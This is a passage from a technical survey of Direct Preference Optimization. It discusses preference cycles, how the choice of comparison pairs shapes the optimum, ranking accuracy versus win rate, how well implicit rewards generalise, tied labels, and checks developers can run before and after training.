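Now suppose the step from the weaker policy to the reference resembles the step from the reference to the target, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l$ is proportional to $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$. The labels then encode the change that turns the reference into the target, which Won and colleagues call differential information. They prove that, up to a constant, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the only score whose best fit to such labels is $\pi^*$.

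The condition also gives an ideal distribution for the losers, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*)^\beta$. Nobody can sample from it without knowing the target, but it suggests that if the target is a more polite model, the losers should be less polite than the reference's answers and otherwise similar to them.

Raters who judge quality don't obviously give labels of this kind. A rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't know how often the model already gives each one, so the choice can hardly mean "give this answer more often than you do now". If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, we can still define the target as the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, and their labels then encode the change from the reference policy to that target. But this follows from how we defined the target, so it gives no new reason to want it.

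The two ways of interpreting a label can give very different results. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and 90% of raters prefer A. If the ideal model should give answers in proportion to the raters' preferences, the reference already does so. DPO instead uses the same labels to determine how far the policy should move from the reference. With $\beta = 1$, it multiplies the reference's 9 to 1 odds by another 9, which raises A's probability to 98.8%.

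*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a general version of this problem affects DPO, IPO and f-DPO. Under mild conditions, a policy that minimizes any of these losses can't both improve on the reference for prompts where the reference is poor and preserve it for prompts where it is already ideal. The result matters only if "ideal" means something like matching the raters' proportions. If it means the RLHF optimum, the reference is ideal only when raters are indifferent between all answers, and DPO then leaves the reference unchanged. The paper's alternative, EXPO, drops the implicit reward and balances the raters' preferences against the reference directly. It had higher win rates than the DPO-style methods in the paper's tests.

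Won and colleagues tested the two readings by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and another instruction dataset, Magpie-Pro, using either the log-ratio or the plain log-probability as the score. Models trained with the log-ratio received higher ratings from a reward model. They conclude that the preference labels in these datasets encode a change from the reference. However, subtracting the reference model's log-probability also changes how far training moves the policy, which could explain the higher ratings whatever the labels encode.

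They also use differential information to explain likelihood displacement. They argue that preferences about many qualities at once should spread probability over more answers and so lower the preferred answer's share. When they forced a version of DPO to keep raising the preferred answer's probability, it did better on knowledge questions but worse on WildBench, which tests how well models follow general instructions. This fits the evidence that displacement is often harmless when many answers are acceptable.

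### Cycles and mixed groups of raters

Pooling raters' preferences can produce a cycle even when every rater is consistent, and no single reward can represent a cycle. Suppose one third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the prompt identified each rater's group, a separate reward for each group would fit.

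Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model requires that 69% prefer A to C, because the odds multiply ($1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$). If only 60% do, the ranking is still consistent, but no set of rewards fits all three percentages.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how badly preferences fail in this way. Let $f(a,b)$ be the log-odds that raters choose $a$ over $b$. DPO predicts these log-odds with a difference of two scores, and such differences always cancel around a triangle. The triangle-curl $I$ is the average square of what remains:

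$$I = \mathbb{E}\big(f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a)\big)^2$$

$I$ is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If a model is flexible enough to express the best score, its excess loss over a perfect predictor is at most $I/24$. If all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2 I/6$.

In the cycle of A, B and C, each log-odds is $\log 2$, so the sum around the triangle is 2.08. The theory assumes that answers are drawn independently, so only two ninths of the triples contain three different answers, and $I$ is 0.96. The excess loss must then lie between 0.018 and 0.040. Its exact value is 0.038, which DPO reaches by giving all three answers the same implicit reward. A predictor that treats each pair separately could agree with 67% of the raters' choices between different answers. The best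 ranking agrees with 56%, and breaking DPO's ties at random agrees with 50%.

Wills and colleagues prove that larger networks leave the part of the error due to triangle-curl unchanged but can make the rest as small as desired. With limited data, a larger network may have more estimation error. Their theory excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. The theory is about how well DPO predicts choices, and better prediction doesn't guarantee that the model writes better answers.

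In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide the excess loss differently, into a part from features that fail to distinguish different answers and a part from disagreements that no score based on those features can fit. They argue that richer features shrink the first part but enlarge the second by exposing more preference cycles, and they extend the result to DPO.

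Dong and colleagues' own example, the same two-thirds cycle, shows that the total excess loss need not change as features become richer. With features that don't distinguish the first answer from the third, the best reward has an excess loss of 0.038, all in the first part. With features that distinguish all three answers, the excess is still 0.038, but all in the second part. If richer features keep every distinction that the coarser ones made, they can express every reward that the coarser ones could, so the lowest possible loss can't rise unless something else restricts the rewards. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss with features of intermediate size. Cycles alone can't explain this, but finite data, imperfect fitting or the limits that their theory puts on rewards could.

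### How the choice of pairs moves the optimum

When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, what DPO learns depends on how the comparisons are sampled, even if the policy can express any distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow the model exactly. Otherwise, collecting more data from the same distribution makes the estimate of the optimum more precise, but the optimum still depends on that distribution.

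If both answers in each pair come from the same distribution, the paper's condition for the optimum requires the implicit rewards to predict each answer's average win rate against answers drawn from that distribution. DPO therefore ranks answers, relative to the reference, by this average win rate.

Suppose answer A beats answer B 51% of the time and answer C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If the three answers are sampled equally often, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 63%. DPO ranks B first, although A wins most of its comparisons with each of the other answers. It would rank A first only if C made up less than 2.5% of the sampled answers.

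In the two-thirds cycle, sampling A, B and C equally gives them equal implicit rewards. If A makes up 60% of the samples and B and C 20% each, C gets the highest implicit reward because it beats A, the most common opponent. C's implicit reward is then 0.27 higher than A's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of C's probability to A's becomes about 15 times what it was under the reference policy, even though the raters' preferences are symmetrical.

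Repeated training can make such effects worse, because the new policy writes the answers for the next comparisons. For IPO on a three-answer cycle with a uniform reference, the paper shows that the policy keeps oscillating and never settles if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Here $a$ is the amount by which each win rate exceeds one half, and $\lambda$ is the share of answers that come from the current policy. $\alpha$ measures how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that training replaces every round. With win rates of two thirds, $\beta = 0.1$ and all answers from the current policy, the left side is 0.93 for a fixed reference and 1.18 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Mixing in answers from a fixed source, or keeping the reference fixed, can therefore stop the oscillation.

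When preferences are strongly ordered, repeated training can cause the opposite problem by concentrating nearly all the probability on one answer. DPO behaved similarly in the paper's analysis.

Simulations with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score answers on several qualities, produced both effects. They included 118 cyclic sets of four answers. The simulation program chose a quality at random for each pair, so it might compare two answers on correctness and the next two on length. Because raters didn't express these cycles themselves, the simulations show what cycles would do but don't measure how common they are.

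### Checks before training

A developer can look for these problems with the preference data and a few small models.

**Coverage.** Counting the comparisons by type of pair, such as which models wrote the two answers and whether one refuses and the other complies, shows which types are rare. In the three-answer example, the count would show that nearly all comparisons left out the best answer. Training a small model twice on the same pairs, the second time with double weight on the rare types, tests whether the mix matters. If the two models differ on held-out pairs much more than two runs with different random seeds do, the result depends on the mix, and it is worth collecting more of the rare comparisons.

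**Cycles.** Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, which can't contain a cycle. Testing for cycles then requires a separate sample, such as 300 prompts answered by the same three models, with a different randomly chosen rater judging each of the three pairs. Some cycles will appear by chance. If raters are indifferent, a quarter of the prompts will have one.

The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as the reverse, because the odds around a triangle multiply to 1. With 60 cycles, we would expect about 30 in each direction, give or take 4. A split of 45 to 15 would therefore be strong evidence against the model. An even split is weaker evidence in its favor, since cycles in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of triangle-curl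 to future work. Estimating it directly takes many raters per pair. With 20 raters per pair, the sum of log-odds around the two-thirds cycle would be 2.1, with a standard error of about 0.8.

To test whether a single reward can fit the raters' preferences, one can train two models of the same size on the same pairs. The first scores each answer separately and predicts choices from the difference, as DPO does. The second reads both answers together and predicts the choice directly, with its predictions averaged over both orders so that position doesn't matter. If the second model has a clearly lower loss on held-out pairs, the preferences probably don't fit any single reward. For example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, the losses would differ by about 0.057 per pair, with a sampling error of about 0.01 for 1,000 held-out pairs. Similar losses are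 stronger evidence that a single reward fits when both models also predict the raters' choices well, since otherwise both may have missed the same pattern.

Researchers can then compare a short DPO run with the scoring model on the same held-out pairs. If the scoring model predicts choices well but DPO's implicit rewards don't, the limitation is more likely to lie in the policy or its training than in the raters, and a sensible next step is to make more of the policy's parameters trainable. If the preferences form a cycle, the remedy is instead to separate the groups of raters or ask them a more specific question.

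## Testing the trained model against the raters' judgments

DPO training starts at an average loss of 0.693. If the loss falls to 0.51, the model may still order half of the pairs wrongly. This happens, for example, when half of the pairs reach a scaled gap of 3, with a loss of 0.05 each, while the other half slip to −0.5, with a loss of 0.97 each. Even a loss near zero covers only the recorded answers, which the model may have memorized. Four measurements give a fuller picture:

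| Measurement | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | The implicit rewards of winner and loser, which give the sign of the preference gap |
| Ranking accuracy | The probabilities of winner and loser under the policy alone |
| Win rate | New outputs from the trained model and from a baseline, as judged by raters |
| Accuracy on new pairs | The implicit rewards of answers that weren't in the training data |

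Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can differ for the same model. The pair in the first section's numerical example has a preference gap of +3, so it counts as correct for reward accuracy, but it counts as wrong for ranking accuracy because the policy still makes the loser more probable than the winner.

### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* derives the loss that a pair must reach before the policy ranks it correctly. Let $c$ be the loser's log-probability minus the winner's under the reference policy. The trained policy makes the winner at least as probable as the loser exactly when

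$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the example, the reference favors the loser by 5 nats, so $c = 5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.55 to 0.47 for the model to rank the winner higher. If the reference favors the loser by 47 nats, it has to fall to 0.009. If the reference favors the winner by 20 nats, the ranking stays correct even at a loss of 2.1. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss alone which answer is more probable.

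The same study measured the ranking accuracy of two public DPO models, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, on the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with preference labels. Both scored 42%, worse than chance. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability. When the study used the average log-probability per token instead, the scores rose to 54% and 53%, only slightly better than chance.

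Training changed few rankings in a study of three models trained on human preferences between dialogue answers. The study tracked 1,000 training pairs. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right order by the time the validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gaps in pairs that the raw ranking already had in the right order.

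Even the ideal DPO policy can rank some pairs wrongly, because it can still give the losing response a higher probability when the reference model strongly favors that response. The study therefore computed the ideal policy's ranking accuracy, which was 97% or more for both models at a typical $\beta$. This figure depends heavily on how unanimous the raters are, and the study had to replace unanimous votes with a share just below 100%, so some of the shortfall may reflect that choice.

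A more basic objection to ranking accuracy is that a model will almost never produce either recorded answer word for word. How it ranks two texts that each have a probability near $e^{-200}$ is weak evidence of what users will see. The study itself doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

### Win rate

To compare the Pythia model's rankings with the quality of its responses, the study had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from different points in training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the model's weights had moved far from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The study suggests that widening the gaps too far damages general writing ability acquired in pretraining. It used only one preference dataset, so the win rate may start to fall at a different point with other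 data.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares policies under a known set of preferences and finds cases where the policy with the lower DPO loss also has the lower win rate. This shows that loss and win rate can conflict even without imperfect training or a bad judge.

For example, suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and B to answer C 90% of the time. The training data contain only pairs in which A beat B, and $\beta = 1$.

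| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Small improvement | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.59 | 52% |
| Severe displacement | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.10 | 17% |

The last policy has by far the lowest loss because it makes A ten times as probable as B. It also gives the worst answer, C, 89% of the time, but the loss doesn't reflect this because C isn't in the data.

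### Implicit rewards on new pairs

Developers often report reward accuracy as a measure of whether DPO worked. *AgenticGen* (2026) trains a model to plan and draft video advertisements, and treats the response with better business results as the preferred one. Accuracy rose from 50.2% before DPO to 57.4% after it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from ranking responses by likelihood and the second from ranking them by implicit reward. This matters little here, since a model that serves as its own reference gives every response an implicit reward of zero, and its reward accuracy is 50% by definition. But we can't tell from the gain whether the trained model makes the better response more probable.

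A separate reward model often scores unfamiliar answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two performed about equally, and the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

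Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and the answers separately. They first trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. They then kept the prompts the same and had a different model write the answers. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, has similar results. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter DPO model, picked the preferred answer 55.4% of the time, while four separate reward models scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. These models had different training data, so we can't attribute the gap to the type of reward alone. The experiments by Lin and colleagues are better evidence about the effect of reward type.

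### Surface token cues

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the implicit reward's weakness to its reliance on individual tokens. A separate reward model computes its score from a hidden vector that summarizes the whole answer. If two answers have similar vectors, training on one also changes the score of the other. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of the specific tokens in an answer.

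Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and training can change only the output vectors of the words. Training raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves the scores of "Sure" and "Never" alone. Those two words therefore keep equal implicit rewards, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions the implicit reward ranks words absent from the training data no better than chance. A separate reward model can rank such words correctly if the hidden vectors already separate agreement from refusal.

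On longer answers, the trained model can agree with the raters less often than chance. Raising the probability of the next word in a preferred answer lowers the probability of other words that could have come there, including those in a paraphrase of that answer. Likewise, lowering the probability of the next word in a rejected answer raises the probability of words in its paraphrases.

To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained small language models to prefer agreement. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

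With only eight answers, a model can fit the training data by learning a few words, so this is an extreme case. Razin and colleagues also used two larger datasets and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
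| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math answers from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did much better than the separate reward model when both were trained on general chat and tested on math and code. Token cues don't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave it as an open question. The result doesn't contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who tested chat, summaries and similar tasks but not math or code.

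A rival explanation is that DPO's task is harder, because its model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is hard, though checking one is easy. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the separate reward model's 98.0%, even though the DPO-trained language model never produced a correct route.

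In theory, a model can give correct answers an implicit reward at least $\delta$ higher than incorrect ones without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that starts with one correct answer in a trillion can therefore learn to rank answers accurately while still producing a correct one only once in about 45 million attempts.

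Two further checks support the token explanation. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't close the gap. The gap also remained after training the separate reward model on the hidden vectors of every intermediate token, which makes that model depend on unfinished text, as the implicit reward does.

A policy may still write good answers when its implicit reward judges them poorly, but a poor implicit reward matters more when developers use it to label new data. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for two more rounds of DPO on its own answers. When a separate reward model chose the winners, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9%. When the implicit reward chose them, the win rate reached only 11.1%.

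### DPO as a pair of logical rules

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, translate preference losses into logical statements. Call an answer valid for a model if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. DPO's loss then corresponds to two rules:

- If the winner is valid for the reference and the loser is valid for the trained model, then the winner is also valid for the trained model.
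- If the winner is valid for the reference and the loser isn't, then the loser isn't valid for the trained model either.

The translation gives each statement of validity a weight equal to the answer's probability. Multiplying the weights gives one total for the winner, $T_w$, and one for the loser, $T_l$ (with the prompt $x$ left out):

$$T_w = \pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l), \qquad T_l = \pi_\theta(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$$

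The log of their ratio, $\log(T_w/T_l)$, is the preference gap.

A rater who picks an answer says something simpler, namely that it is better than the other one. The rater says nothing about the reference model, and doesn't say whether either answer is good enough to give. Both of DPO's rules apply only when the winner is valid for the reference. If it isn't, they hold automatically, although the rater's judgment is just as relevant. (The actual loss uses probabilities instead of true and false, so it still trains on such pairs.)

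The rules allow both answers to be valid, which suits a rater who likes both. But the loss counts only cases in which at least one answer is valid for the trained model, so training can, without penalty, move probability to the case where neither is. This is likelihood displacement in logical form. Few raters who choose one answer over another mean that the model should stop giving either. Richardson and colleagues find DPO's restriction on which cases count "hard to justify from first principles".

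The logical reading describes the formula and is not a prediction of what training will do. The probability of any long text is tiny, so the threshold for validity is only a way to interpret the rules. The loss also follows from the Bradley-Terry model and from the Gaussian assumption of Hu and colleagues.

The translation is more useful for finding new losses. Richardson and colleagues calculate that up to 4.3 billion losses can be built from the same four probabilities as DPO's. They tested a few simpler losses that use no reference model on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The best won 52.0% of comparisons against contrastive preference optimization, an older method, and the best loss varied between datasets.

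### What a label leaves out

A rater might score two answers 9 and 8, score them 3 and 2, or toss a coin between them, and the label would be the same. The label also leaves out the reason for the choice, as *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out. One rater may choose an answer for its accuracy and another for its politeness, so the model could learn to favor either quality.

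Ties are common. According to *TODO* (2024), 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs in UltraFeedback have identical scores, as do 12.1% of the pairs in a widely used subset with one winner and one loser per prompt. GPT-4 gave those scores, so these figures don't show how often people would be indifferent. In Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, 29.4% of votes are ties.

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers usually discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping such pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO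 kept the trained model closer to the reference model but made its translations worse.

Leaving them out has a cost too. A model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1, so it was almost certain about differences that barely existed. Chen and colleagues' remedy uses an older extension of Bradley-Terry by Rao and Kupper. With $u$ for the scaled preference gap, the chance that the first answer wins becomes

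$$\sigma(u - \alpha)$$

The second answer wins with probability $\sigma(-u - \alpha)$, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so that equally good answers tie half the time. For pairs with a clear winner, the loss is the DPO loss with a target margin of 1.1, and tied pairs pull the gap $u$ toward zero.

The table shows how well implicit rewards identified new pairs as clear or tied, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the Rao-Kupper rule.

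| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper version on both | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The Rao-Kupper version translated about as well as DPO trained on pairs with a clear preference, and it stayed closer to the reference model. It can therefore use ties in training, though in these tests they didn't raise the model's best translation quality.

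A tie option still doesn't show whether both answers are bad. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, use the scores to decide how to train on each pair. On UltraFeedback's scale of 1 to 10, they accept answers that score at least 7 and reject those below 4. If both answers are bad, the loss lowers the loser's probability without training the model to imitate the winner. If both are equally good, it trains only on the winner.

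Their method outperformed SimPO in their tests. Its term for rejected answers, $\log(1 - \pi(y_l \mid x))$, has almost no gradient when the whole answer's probability is near zero. For long texts, the term can work only if $\pi$ is something like an average probability per token.

### A test procedure

A developer can run four tests after training and should start with the easiest, which is reward accuracy on the training pairs. If this accuracy is low, the likely causes are too little training or a misspecified model, and testing on new pairs would add little.

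Computing the implicit reward requires the exact reference policy used in training. When that policy is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, replaces its probabilities with a constant 1. The test then measures ranking accuracy instead of reward accuracy, so results with and without the reference policy aren't comparable.

To test whether the model's preferences hold up under paraphrasing, evaluators can take about 300 new pairs that the model orders correctly and have another model reword both answers. Raters should check a sample to confirm that they still prefer the same answers. If many of the model's preference gaps change sign, it was wrong to assume that a gain in one text's likelihood carries over to other texts with the same meaning. If a separate reward model trained on the same data also fails, the rewording may have changed the quality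 of the answers, or the training data may be too narrow.

**Length and style.** To test whether the model favors length or formatting, evaluators can pad an answer without adding information, or turn its paragraphs into a bulleted list, and keep only the pairs where raters have no preference. The average difference in implicit reward between the two versions should be near zero. If the longer version scores higher, evaluators can divide each implicit reward by the number of tokens. If the advantage then disappears, it probably came from adding up small changes over more tokens, so it was a mistake to assume that the summed score is neutral about length.

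If the advantage remains, or if formatting alone changes the gap, the model has probably learned a habit common among winning answers. In that case, the assumption that labels reflect the substance of the answers is wrong. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives evidence of this on UltraFeedback. Training a small adapter that adjusts interpretable features inside a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lowered the loss mainly through features of presentation, not through concepts such as honesty.

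**Similar texts with opposite meanings.** "You can take these two drugs together" and "You can't take these two drugs together" differ by one word, but only one is safe advice for a given pair of drugs. For a loss based on distances, one test is to compare the feature distance between such sentences with the distance between paraphrases. If the opposites are closer, the assumption that the features capture what raters care about is mistaken. A check of the distance before training can miss this if it didn't include such pairs.

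With an ordinary likelihood, the loss doesn't involve a feature space, so a failure means something different. If training on such pairs, like "No" and "Never", lowers both answers' log-probabilities, then it was wrong to assume that training could lower the losing answer's probability without affecting the winning answer's.

Raters can compare the trained model with the starting model on 400 new prompts, using one answer from each model per prompt. They should see the two answers in random order and be able to answer "equal" or "both bad" as well as choose a winner. If they choose a winner every time, the standard error of the win rate is again about 2.5 percentage points. Ties make the result less precise. It also helps to compare win rates among answers of similar length.

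The same raters should judge about 100 training pairs without seeing the original labels. If they often disagree with clear labels, the labels don't represent these raters' preferences, which is a particular risk when another model supplied the labels. If they agree with the labels but don't prefer the trained model's new answers, the training pairs probably don't cover what the model now writes, and the remedy is to collect comparisons of its current outputs.

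A model can also win most comparisons while raters mark many of the pairs "both bad". In that case, the mistaken assumption is that a better answer is a good one. More pairs of the same kind won't correct this, so the developer needs either better answers to train on or ratings of individual answers.
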